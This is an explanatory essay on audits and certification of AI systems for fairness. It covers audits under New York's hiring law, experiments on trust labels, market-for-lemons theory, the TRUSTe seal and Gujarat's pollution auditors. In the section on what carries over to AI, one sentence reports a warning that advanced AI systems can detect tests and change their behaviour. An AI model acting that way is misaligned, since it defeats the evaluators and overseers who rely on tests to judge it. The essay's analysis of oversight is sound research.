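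An audit of the employer's hiring tool would not detect a skew in who saw the job ad. Suppose Facebook shows an ad for a mechanic's job to 940 men and 60 women, and a tenth of each group apply. The employer's software then recommends half of the 94 men and half of the 6 women. Both groups are selected at the same rate, so the tool's impact ratio is 1, but the employer has 47 men and 3 women to interview.

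The investigation led to two official findings. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. It had argued that its software finds the people most interested in what an advertiser offers, as a sports brand does by advertising in a sports magazine. The comparison is weak for jobs, because a woman can buy running shoes without seeing them advertised but cannot apply for a vacancy she never learns of. A system that learns from past clicks will also tend to repeat whatever divisions those clicks reflect.

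The European rulings changed Meta's legal position, but their effect on its software is less clear. In the United States, researchers had found similar patterns in Facebook's advertisements by 2019, and a related case led to a technical change. To settle a Justice Department case about housing advertisements in 2022, Meta agreed to build a system that narrows the gap between the people an advertiser targets and the people who see the advertisement, and to let an independent reviewer check whether it meets agreed targets. Unlike Local Law 144, the settlement requires a specific result, and someone has the power to enforce it.

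### Cover or progress?

Critics argue that weak audits do harm by making bad systems look legitimate. Ragnedda and Ruiu call one version of this "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice, such as predicting patients' costs instead of their needs, and an auditor then checks only whether the system carries out that choice evenly. The public sees an audited system and does not debate the choice, which can happen without anyone intending it.

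New York's audits offer some support for the charge. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, although the published version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based entirely on test data marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

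The same critics would still keep audits. Ragnedda and Ruiu call them necessary and would widen them to cover who set the system's goal and who can contest its decisions. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the New York law's metrics and data requirements to help other cities and states write better laws. Their firm sells audits, so it has an interest in more of them.

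The value of an audit also depends on what would happen without it. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2020 review of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, which found that they varied widely in how much attention they paid to adverse impact. Employers that drop the software may go back to recruiters, and no law requires employers to publish recruiters' selection rates. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs to comply, but this does not show whether its hiring became fairer.

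A poor audit may still be worth publishing, but only if it contains numbers that others can check. Local Law 144 makes auditors disclose how many applicants they left out because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues used these counts to work out that many reassuring ratios might be wrong, which they could not have done from a seal marked only "passed".

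## Experiments on whether certificates raise trust

Few loan applicants will read an audit report. If they learn about a certification, it will be from a seal on the lender's website, so its effect on their trust depends on how they react to the seal. Researchers have usually tested this by describing an invented AI system, telling people it is certified, and asking how much they would trust it. Some of these experiments found a clear rise in trust, and others found none.

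### Labels on imaginary systems

Scharowski and colleagues tested the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss seal for digital services, on 302 adults in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and sex. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it, both from 0 to 100. After reading about the label, they rated the same two systems again, knowing that both had earned it.

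| | Before the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The label raised trust in high-stakes systems by an average of 9 points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 11), so chance is not a plausible explanation. But reactions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points. People still trusted a certified system that decides about jobs, loans or diagnoses less than an uncertified one that recommends music, plans a route or compares prices.

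The main weakness is the before-and-after design, which had no control group that rated the systems twice without hearing about a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers explained the label, asked how important its criteria were, and asked whether people would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI system that had it. The 71% who said yes then had a reason to give a higher second rating, either to be consistent or to please the researchers, and this may explain some of the nine-point increase.

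In the first of three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), 128 people imagined applying to a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half of them also saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI, and the other half served as a comparison group. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their cognitive trust (whether the system is competent), affective trust (whether it means well) and intention to use such systems.

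The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed an EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third tested the detailed label on 846 people, nearly all of them living in the UK, and included a music recommender as a low-stakes case. The table gives the increase compared with people who saw no label.

| | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
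|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, simple label | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second experiment, simple label | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second experiment, detailed label | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third experiment, detailed label, low stakes | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |
| Third experiment, detailed label, high stakes | +0.81 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

All of these effects are large for a small picture and a paragraph of explanation, but they vary between experiments. The same simple label on the same invented system raised cognitive trust more than twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, a difference of about four standard errors. Both samples were recruited through social media and direct messages, averaged 28 years of age and lived mostly in Germany, so differences in recruitment, age or country don't explain the gap. The third experiment had the largest and most representative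 sample, so its estimates are probably the best guide.

Even there, the comparison favoured the label, because the unlabelled group read that their system had not received a certificate. Participants had first read that a certificate shows a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy". Telling both groups about certification made them equally aware of it, which is good experimental practice. But a real lender without a certificate would not mention certification, and might lose less trust than MyJob did.

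The affective results are also odd, because the scale included the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being", which a panel that checks software against a list of criteria can't establish. People seem to have taken the label as a sign of general goodness. A seal for sound data protection might likewise make a lender look kinder or fairer, even though no one has checked whether it is.

De Almeida's team also concluded that the label makes people want to use a system by making them trust it, because the label's effect on intentions disappeared once the team took trust into account. The data fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. Participants answered the trust and intention questions in one sitting about a fictional system, and in the second experiment their answers on cognitive trust predicted their stated intentions almost perfectly. Both sets of questions may have measured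 the same favourable impression.

### Grades, and products without a label

A pass-or-fail label gives people information only about the systems that passed. Pfeuffer (2026) tested a graded label in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, using traffic-light colours like those of the Nutri-Score on European food. One hundred people rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants from fictional brands. The better the grade, the more they trusted a product, the more willing they were to use it and the more money they thought it was worth. The grade did not change their opinion of the brand.

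Products with no label got about the same ratings as products with a middling grade. An earlier experiment, Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2026), used labels that covered only data security and privacy, and people gave unlabelled products the same benefit of the doubt. Pfeuffer points out that while certification is voluntary, a missing pass-or-fail label is ambiguous, because the product may have failed or nobody may have assessed it. People who assume nobody assessed it will trust a bad product about as much as an average one.

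A red label corrects that assumption, which makes grades attractive. But a company expecting a red label does better by showing no label, so a voluntary scheme would tend to lose the grades that protect people. The experiment shows that participants understood the label and believed it, but they had little information besides the colours. In a shop, they would also have prices, reviews and a familiar brand to consider.

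Certifying one system can lower people's trust in an uncertified one. In the third experiment with MyJob, each participant rated two systems, such as one that screened job applicants and one that screened university applicants. Only the first system ever had a certification label, and only some participants saw it. Those participants rated the uncertified system about 0.3 points lower on cognitive trust than people who had seen no certified system. This drop was more than a third as large as the certified system's gain.

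Everyone in the experiment knew that labels existed and that the second system lacked one, so this loss came from the contrast with a certified system. In lending, one bank's certificate would make its competitors look less competent although nothing about them had changed. Customers would be right to trust a competitor less if it avoided the audit because it expected to fail, but a small credit union that couldn't afford the audit would lose the same 0.3 points.

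### Seals that made no difference

A similar preregistered experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense, because relying on a seal means relying on the issuer's judgment. But participants already had their own opinions of the issuer, and people who trust institutions may differ from other people in many ways, so a better-regarded issuer might not have raised trust among the rest.

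In a later experiment, *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest as much of it as they liked. Some got a software adviser with no information about its quality. Others got the same software with either a certificate for unbiased processes from TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections, or a mathematical proof that it would always invest in line with the client's attitude to risk. A last group got a certified human adviser.

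| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Software, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Software, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

There were no statistically significant differences between the three software advisers in trust or average investment. The experiment was large enough to make the trust result informative. The 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect runs from about −0.31 to +0.11 points, which excludes a rise like the one the Swiss survey found for high-stakes systems, equivalent to 0.36 points on this scale. The investment result is less conclusive, since the data are compatible with a certificate lowering the average investment by about €5,000 or raising it by €10,000.

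Verification made people more confident that they understood how the adviser worked (3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 with no information), but it didn't increase their trust in the adviser. Wischnewski and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in 2024, when the seals participants wanted most, those for mathematical verification, were also the ones they understood least.

*Explained or Certified?*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises a third experiment in which a seal did not raise trust, this time with a system that people actually tried. The 436 participants told an AI system what they liked to eat and got a recommendation for breakfast. Some then saw a seal, some an explanation of how the system had chosen, some both and some neither. Trust averaged 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 with neither. The explanations raised scores on factual questions about the system by 0.62 points out of 11,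 but they did not raise trust either. The seal was new to everyone and a breakfast recommendation carries little risk, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a well-known seal on a credit model.

### When a certified system makes mistakes

People who use a system for a while can judge it for themselves. Wischnewski and three co-authors studied how this changes a certificate's effect on trust in an experiment presented in 2026, which OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises. In the experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was certified for only some of them, and it was either reliable or unreliable.

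Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 versus 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant about it (3.67 versus 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and how reliable the system had been mattered most.

However, the certificate also raised people's expectations, so an unreliable system disappointed them more if it was certified than if it wasn't. This disappointment was associated with lower trust. A company that gets a certificate for a weak product may therefore gain customers at first but lose their goodwill faster.

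In one finding that seems to point the other way, people with the unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if they believed it was certified. That is useful because people often stop listening to a system after a few errors, even when it is right. But a certificate improves people's judgment only if they also go on rejecting bad advice. Suppose a system gives 60 pieces of good advice and 40 pieces of bad advice, and a user follows half of each. If a certificate leads her to follow 80% of each, she follows 18 more pieces of good advice (48 instead of 30) but also 12 more pieces of bad advice (32 instead of 20).

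The robo-advisor experiment ended with a similar test. After people had decided how much to invest, the researchers told half of them that the adviser had made 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This changed people's trust substantially, whereas the certificate had not.

Experience may do much less to correct misplaced trust in a system's fairness. Someone looking for bacteria can find out that the system was wrong, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't find out whether she would have repaid, and she never sees how the lender treated the other 1,999 applicants. If she wrongly believes a fairness seal on the lender's website, her own experience is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The initial effect of a certificate, which wore off in the bacteria experiment, could therefore last much longer in lending or hiring. This remains a guess, because nobody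 in these experiments had to judge a system's fairness from its results.

### Why the results differ

With the results converted to a scale from 0 to 100, labels raised cognitive trust by 13 to 44 points in the MyJob experiments and trust by 7 to 9 points in the Swiss survey. The TÜV certificate lowered trust by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results vary so much, but none of them alone fits every result.

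Trust in the issuer is the best-supported candidate explanation for why some certificates raise trust and others don't, based on Wischnewski and colleagues' 2024 findings. It would also explain why a new seal didn't raise trust in a breakfast recommender. But it doesn't easily explain why a certificate from TÜV, one of the most familiar German certifiers, had no effect, while MyJob's label, from an unnamed foundation, had a large one.

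Another possibility is that a certificate helps only where trust starts low. Tausch and colleagues call this a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing. The Swiss survey fits this idea loosely, since trust rose more for the high-stakes systems, which started at 49, than for the low-stakes ones, which started at 67. The third MyJob experiment does not fit, because the label worked about equally well at both levels of stakes. The robo-advisor result doesn't fit either. The uncertified version scored 3.16 out of 5, or 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, close to where the high-stakes systems in Switzerland started. If there is a tipping point, it varies by product.

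People's assumptions about regulation may also affect whether a certificate raises their trust. Pfeuffer cites evidence that many people wrongly believe safeguards are already in place for AI in areas such as healthcare and recruitment. Someone who thinks that a bank's software must have passed an official inspection learns nothing new from a certificate.

The wording could matter more than any of this. In the third experiment, participants who saw the label on MyJob read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants with the certified robo-advisor read that TÜV had tested it and that it met the necessary standards, followed by a warning that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". That warning is accurate for most certificates, but few companies would print it. If it cancelled the certificate's effect, then part of the trust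 a certificate normally adds comes from people assuming it guarantees more than it does. An inexpensive experiment could settle this by showing the same certificate with and without the warning.

All of these experiments also use invented systems, which probably inflates the positive results. An invented system has no reputation or price history, and participants know nobody who has used it, so a label is one of the few things they can go by. They also risk nothing by stating their intentions. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI system with a label and 6% one without. Tausch and colleagues mention a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called professional designations or certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. Yet when participants in their own experiment had to name a sum of money, the certificate barely affected it, and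 even that sum was hypothetical. A field experiment in which a real lender showed its seal to a random half of visitors and counted the applications would be far better evidence of what people do.

### What people expect "fair" to mean

Before the survey, the Swiss researchers asked 12 people in long interviews whether each of the Digital Trust Label's four groups of criteria covered what they had expected from its name. Eleven indicated that the security criteria did, compared with 9 for data protection, 8 for reliability, and 2 for "fair user interaction".

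That category covers, among other things, whether users get equal treatment and whether the provider uses their data to discriminate on service or price. One interviewee, a retired teacher, asked "what is fair?" and said such terms were too subjective to measure the way natural science measures things. Another asked what the phrase referred to and who monitored it. There were only 12 interviewees, ten of them women and five of them students, so the exact proportions mean little. But the choice of interviewees can't easily explain the gap between 11 and 2, because the same people answered both questions.

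The 302 people in the survey rated the importance of the fairness criteria at 81 out of 100, so lack of interest is not the reason. Reliability scored lower, at 77, while data protection and security scored a little higher, at 85 and 88. A company that puts the word "fair" on a seal is therefore using a word that people care about and interpret in different ways.

Online shoppers also misread WebTrust, a seal for a website's business practices and security. In a 1999 study that Tausch and colleagues recount, people who saw the seal expected better products, although it did not cover product quality.

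Some of the Swiss interviewees warned that the label could lead to "blind trust" because it did not report how often a system was right. One suggested a criterion that the AI had been correct 99% of the time instead of 80%. In the survey, 81% preferred a system that had the label but only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI, so a label evidently appeals to many people even when it doesn't address those concerns.

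### Who people want to do the certifying

People have clearer views on who should certify AI systems than on what the criteria should be. In the Swiss interviews, participants wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess. One described the ideal auditor as a non-governmental organisation with the necessary expertise and "without any vested interest". Participants also worried about having too many labels, as with organic food, where one interviewee counted 20.

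OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups favoured independent organisations as certifiers, and government agencies were also popular. Private companies were unpopular because people expected conflicts of interest, and only one lay user supported them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Janiesch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about AI labels inspired by the EU's energy labels. Its interviewees were more divided, with some preferring self-certification and others third-party certification.

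The dislike of private certifiers is a problem for the existing market, where companies do much of the certifying. Since the Swiss survey, the Digital Trust Label has passed from a non-profit foundation to the company SGS, and people who learned of the change might view the label less favorably.

*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. In a conjoint experiment, people judge hypothetical options that differ in several features at once, and researchers infer from the answers how much each feature counts. The choice of certifying organisation had the most influence on how trustworthy an AI application seemed. How often the certifier repeated its checks and which criteria it used had a moderate influence. A code of conduct or a company's self-certification made almost no difference.

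The method ranks features against each other, and the ranking depends on the options the researchers offer. Including one disreputable certifier, for example, would make the choice of certifier look more important. Still, the low value people put on self-certification matters in Europe, where the makers of most high-risk systems will assess their own products. The CE mark may stop impressing people once they learn that the maker awarded it.

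Kahdan and colleagues also found that, for high-risk uses, people were more convinced by a certificate for the AI application itself than by one for the way a company develops or manages its AI. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's whole management system was the most convincing. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, so a bank that advertises it next to a loan application form is offering the kind of certificate that people find less convincing for high-risk uses like lending.

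Experts and lay users disagreed more about what should happen after certification. The experts in the interviews were initially more sceptical and said their trust would depend on how rigorous the process was, while lay users tended to take a certificate as a good sign in itself. Experts suggested technical measures such as cryptographic labels to stop companies from faking certificates, while lay users wanted strict laws and criminal penalties. Lay users were content with a yearly check, but the experts wanted a new one whenever the system changed, which would mean twelve a year for a lender that retrains its credit model every month.

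## Whether a certificate shows that a system deserves trust

A certificate can persuade people to trust a system whether or not the system is fair. That added trust is justified only if fair systems get certified more often than unfair ones. Whether they do depends on how much certification costs companies with fair systems and companies with unfair ones, who checks the systems, and who pays for the checks. Economists have worked out much of the theory, but the best evidence comes from industries other than AI.

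### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose banks buy credit-scoring software from equal numbers of careful and careless vendors. Careful vendors test for unfairness and spend $85,000 a year per customer on software that is worth $100,000 to a bank. Careless vendors spend $50,000 on software worth $60,000. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $80,000. Careful vendors then lose at least $5,000 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop testing, and banks can buy only software worth $60,000.

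A certificate can prevent this by letting careful vendors charge $100,000, but only if it costs more to get for a bad product than for a good one. Suppose the audit costs careful vendors $10,000, leaving them $5,000 per sale. A careless vendor that would have to spend $45,000 to pass would also make $5,000, but it makes $10,000 by staying uncertified, so it doesn't apply. If it could pass by paying $10,000 and filling in a questionnaire, it would apply too, and banks would again have to guess which vendors are careful. Charging every vendor more would not help, because a $50,000 fee would drive away the careful vendors as well.

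*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. It classes fairness as a "credence attribute", which outsiders can detect only as a trend over many observations. A certifier can collect the thousands of decisions needed to compare groups. Outsiders cannot observe other qualities, such as whether a developer tested its system properly, so a certifier needs inside information to check them.

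Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a certificate can fail. A company may get it without meeting the criteria, or the criteria may not achieve the scheme's purpose. A lender that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has carefully documented an 18-point gap in approval rates could be an example of the second failure. To prevent the first, Cihon and colleagues recommend that independent assessors check repeatedly and gather their own evidence, and that companies face serious consequences for failing.

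Cihon and colleagues also cite evidence that certification can work. Companies certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, were more likely to have environmental management practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, and Cihon and colleagues note that firms with higher revenues tend to adopt standards more thoroughly, so revenue may explain part of the pattern.

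### Certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI is already a market for lemons because companies that invest in fairness and safety cannot prove it to customers. If these companies publish their systems' weaknesses, regulators, competitors and people suing them can use the information against them, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. The paper cites a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

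They propose independent certification based on outcomes, meaning what happens to people once a system is in use. A certifier of a lender might check whether more creditworthy people in group B get loans, instead of only reviewing policies or testing the model before release. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Digital Trust Label, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

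They propose several levels of certificate, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence of benefit, but acknowledge that no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit exist. For the lowest level, an outside body would verify evidence that many companies already produce, such as test results and incident records. That makes the scheme easier to start, but its lowest level could end up resembling the process certificates they find inadequate.

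Papakonstantinou and colleagues see a precedent in SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how companies protect customer data. It became practically compulsory once large corporate customers demanded it. But that demand doesn't ensure that the certificates are accurate. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower in March 2026 accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied producing the reports and said it supplies templates to independent auditors, according to Development Corporate. The allegations are unproven, but a company that needs a certificate only to close a sale has little reason to pay for a demanding audit.

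### When only some buyers understand

Even an accurate certificate may not be enough. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model two companies that each choose whether to sell a reliable AI system or an unreliable one. The reliable system is slower and costs more to build and run. Its maker can buy a certificate, which is always accurate, but only some users understand it, and the rest choose by price and speed.

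Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reliable system saves each user $10 in errors, causes a delay that users would pay $1 to avoid, and costs $2 more per user to run. If 20% of users understand the certificate and the company cannot raise that share, the average user sees a benefit of $2 minus $1 for the delay, or $1. This is less than the extra running cost, so neither company builds the reliable system, although it would be worth $7 per user before development costs. Either company would have a reason to build it only if more than 30% of users understood the certificate, and a higher development cost would raise that threshold.

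Zhang and colleagues describe a "quality trap" in which both companies sell unreliable systems, even though everyone together would be better off if one of them sold a reliable one. The researchers compare three remedies. Standardised certificates help by increasing the share of users who understand them. Minimum quality standards ban unreliable systems, which makes sense for medical advice but could remove cheap tools that are good enough for casual drafting. Liability makes companies pay for the harm their errors cause, so it works even if no user understands the certificate.

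The model contains no data and concerns reliability, not fairness. Its conclusions may be too optimistic for fairness, because it assumes the people who choose a system also enjoy its benefits. A bank chooses its credit-scoring system, but applicants suffer if that system is unfair. Even if every applicant understood the certificate, the bank would have little reason to pay for a fairer system unless applicants could go elsewhere or the law made unfairness expensive.

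An experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for providing simple information. Participants could hand over decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Seeing each system's accuracy score helped people avoid bad ones enough to offset a doubling in their number. But with full information, participants handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. People may therefore understand a certificate and still not act on it.

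### How much a certificate should raise confidence

Suppose 90% of fair systems and 60% of unfair ones obtain a certificate. Out of 100 fair and 100 unfair systems, 150 are certified, and 90 of those are fair. Someone who was 50% confident that a system was fair should become 60% confident on learning that it is certified. In general, if *q* is the person's earlier confidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(fair | certified) = 0.9*q* ÷ [0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*)].

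| Confidence beforehand | If the system is certified | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 6% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 86% | 50% |

In this example, a missing certificate is stronger evidence of unfairness than a certificate is of fairness. Unfair systems are four times as likely as fair ones to lack a certificate (40% against 10%), but fair systems are only 1.5 times as likely as unfair ones to have one (90% against 60%).

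Making the certificate harder for unfair systems to get would raise confidence much more than making it easier for fair systems to get. If only 10% of unfair systems obtained it, confidence would rise from 50% to 90%, instead of to 60%. If all fair systems obtained it, confidence would rise only to 62.5%.

These figures also depend on who applies. Suppose 90% and 60% are the pass rates among applicants. If every maker of an unfair system applies, but half the makers of fair systems don't because their reputations are already good, only 45% of fair systems are certified, compared with 60% of unfair ones. A certificate should then lower confidence that a system is fair from 50% to 43%.

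### A privacy seal that pointed the wrong way

That happened with TRUSTe, the best-known privacy seal for websites in the 2000s. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested about half a million popular websites. The software entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed any programs the site offered and scanned for spyware.

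| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference was still statistically significant when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

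TRUSTe relied mainly on companies' descriptions of their own practices and collected fees from the companies it certified. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about certified sites and never concluded that any of them required a site to change. Edelman estimates that the share of certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from zero in 1998, when TRUSTe had few members, to 3.4% in early 2006. Edelman used a slightly different set of sites for this series and assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. The seal's reputation may have come from trustworthy early members and then benefited less trustworthy sites that joined later.

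TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because the seal could have improved every site that got it and still have attracted worse sites than average. Edelman also measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not fully cover, and he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But the seal still misled visitors who took it as a sign of general good conduct.

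The case against TRUSTe later grew stronger when the FTC (2015) settled a complaint alleging that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) report that the penalty was $200,000.

BBBOnLine evaluated applicants for its seal in more detail, and the seal did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although a result that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time if its sites were no better than others. The stricter evaluation also made the seal slow and expensive to run. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and then stopped accepting new applicants, while TRUSTe's seal continued.

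### Changing who pays the auditor

Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. This happened even though auditors had to renew their official approval every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for false reports.

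Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, at first 45,000 rupees.
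- They sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

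Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Limiting the influence of readings from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system reduces the average drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

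The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. In 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What carries over to AI

In much AI certification, as in Gujarat's old system, the company chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. An AI regulator could instead collect a standard fee from all lenders and assign the auditors. But audits would have to be compulsory, because a lender assigned a strict auditor could withdraw from a voluntary scheme. Even in Gujarat, where factories risked closure if they submitted no audit, about 30% did not submit one in a typical year.

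Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, and the engineers in Gujarat typically returned about ten days after the auditor. A second auditor of an AI system could run the same version of the model on the same applicants and expect nearly identical rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "inter-rater reliability" to mean how consistently auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and a certification scheme could measure and publish this.

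The auditors would still need a standard for passing. The law limits each pollutant in a factory's wastewater, so an honest measurement is enough to decide whether the factory complies. Fairness has no agreed pass mark, so honest auditors who use different metrics could reach opposite verdicts on the same lender. With random assignment, a lender's certification would then depend on which auditor it got, unless the scheme had already fixed the metric, the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap.

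A certificate also has to stay accurate as the model changes. Suppose a lender retrains its model every month, and each retraining has a 5% chance of pushing it outside the standard. If nobody checks or corrects it, the model has a 46% chance of failing at least once within a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "live certification", in which a certificate is automatically downgraded or flagged for review after an important change. Someone would have to define which changes are important, and the certifier would need a way to learn about them that doesn't depend on the company choosing to report them.

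Advance notice is a problem in both fields. Factories knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most advanced AI systems can increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour. A lender's simple credit model cannot do this, but the lender could submit one version for testing and use another. Surprise checks on live decisions would catch the substitution.

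### Is a weak check better than none?

Critics say that lax certificates, like weak audits, can earn systems trust they don't deserve. Lax certificates can also displace better protection. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, citing TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped found TRUSTe, told the agency that year that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

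Supporters reply that without certification, people would have to take companies at their word. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report, argues that developers should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed, and suggests independent certification as one way to provide that proof. It quotes advocacy groups that object to making underfunded agencies or injured users prove harm instead.

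This is a good argument for outside checks, but it does not justify every certificate. TRUSTe's seal was an outside check, yet in Edelman's data, sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. Certification is also only one kind of outside check. Regulators can investigate, injured people can sue, and researchers can test systems without the company's permission. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves want certification to add to regulation, not replace it.

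Certifiers need incentives too. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* warns that even rigorous evaluations can fall short if people lack confidence in the evaluators' competence and impartiality. Edelman points out that a certifier is paid only when it grants a certificate. He suggests making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes and having regulators publish complaints about certified companies. Both measures would penalize certifiers for issuing false certificates.

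### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare the measured fairness of certified and uncertified AI systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report none, though one would help their case. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) calls certification "currently understudied".

Certified companies are no longer hard to find. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft all have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA. A researcher could start by comparing the impact ratios published under New York City's law for hiring software from certified and uncertified vendors. This comparison would be rough because many of the audits lack data on applicants' race or sex, and employers can avoid publishing bad results. Running certified and uncertified products on the same applicants would give a better comparison. To learn whether certification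 makes systems fairer or merely attracts companies whose systems were already fair, the researcher would also have to test the products before their makers applied for certification.
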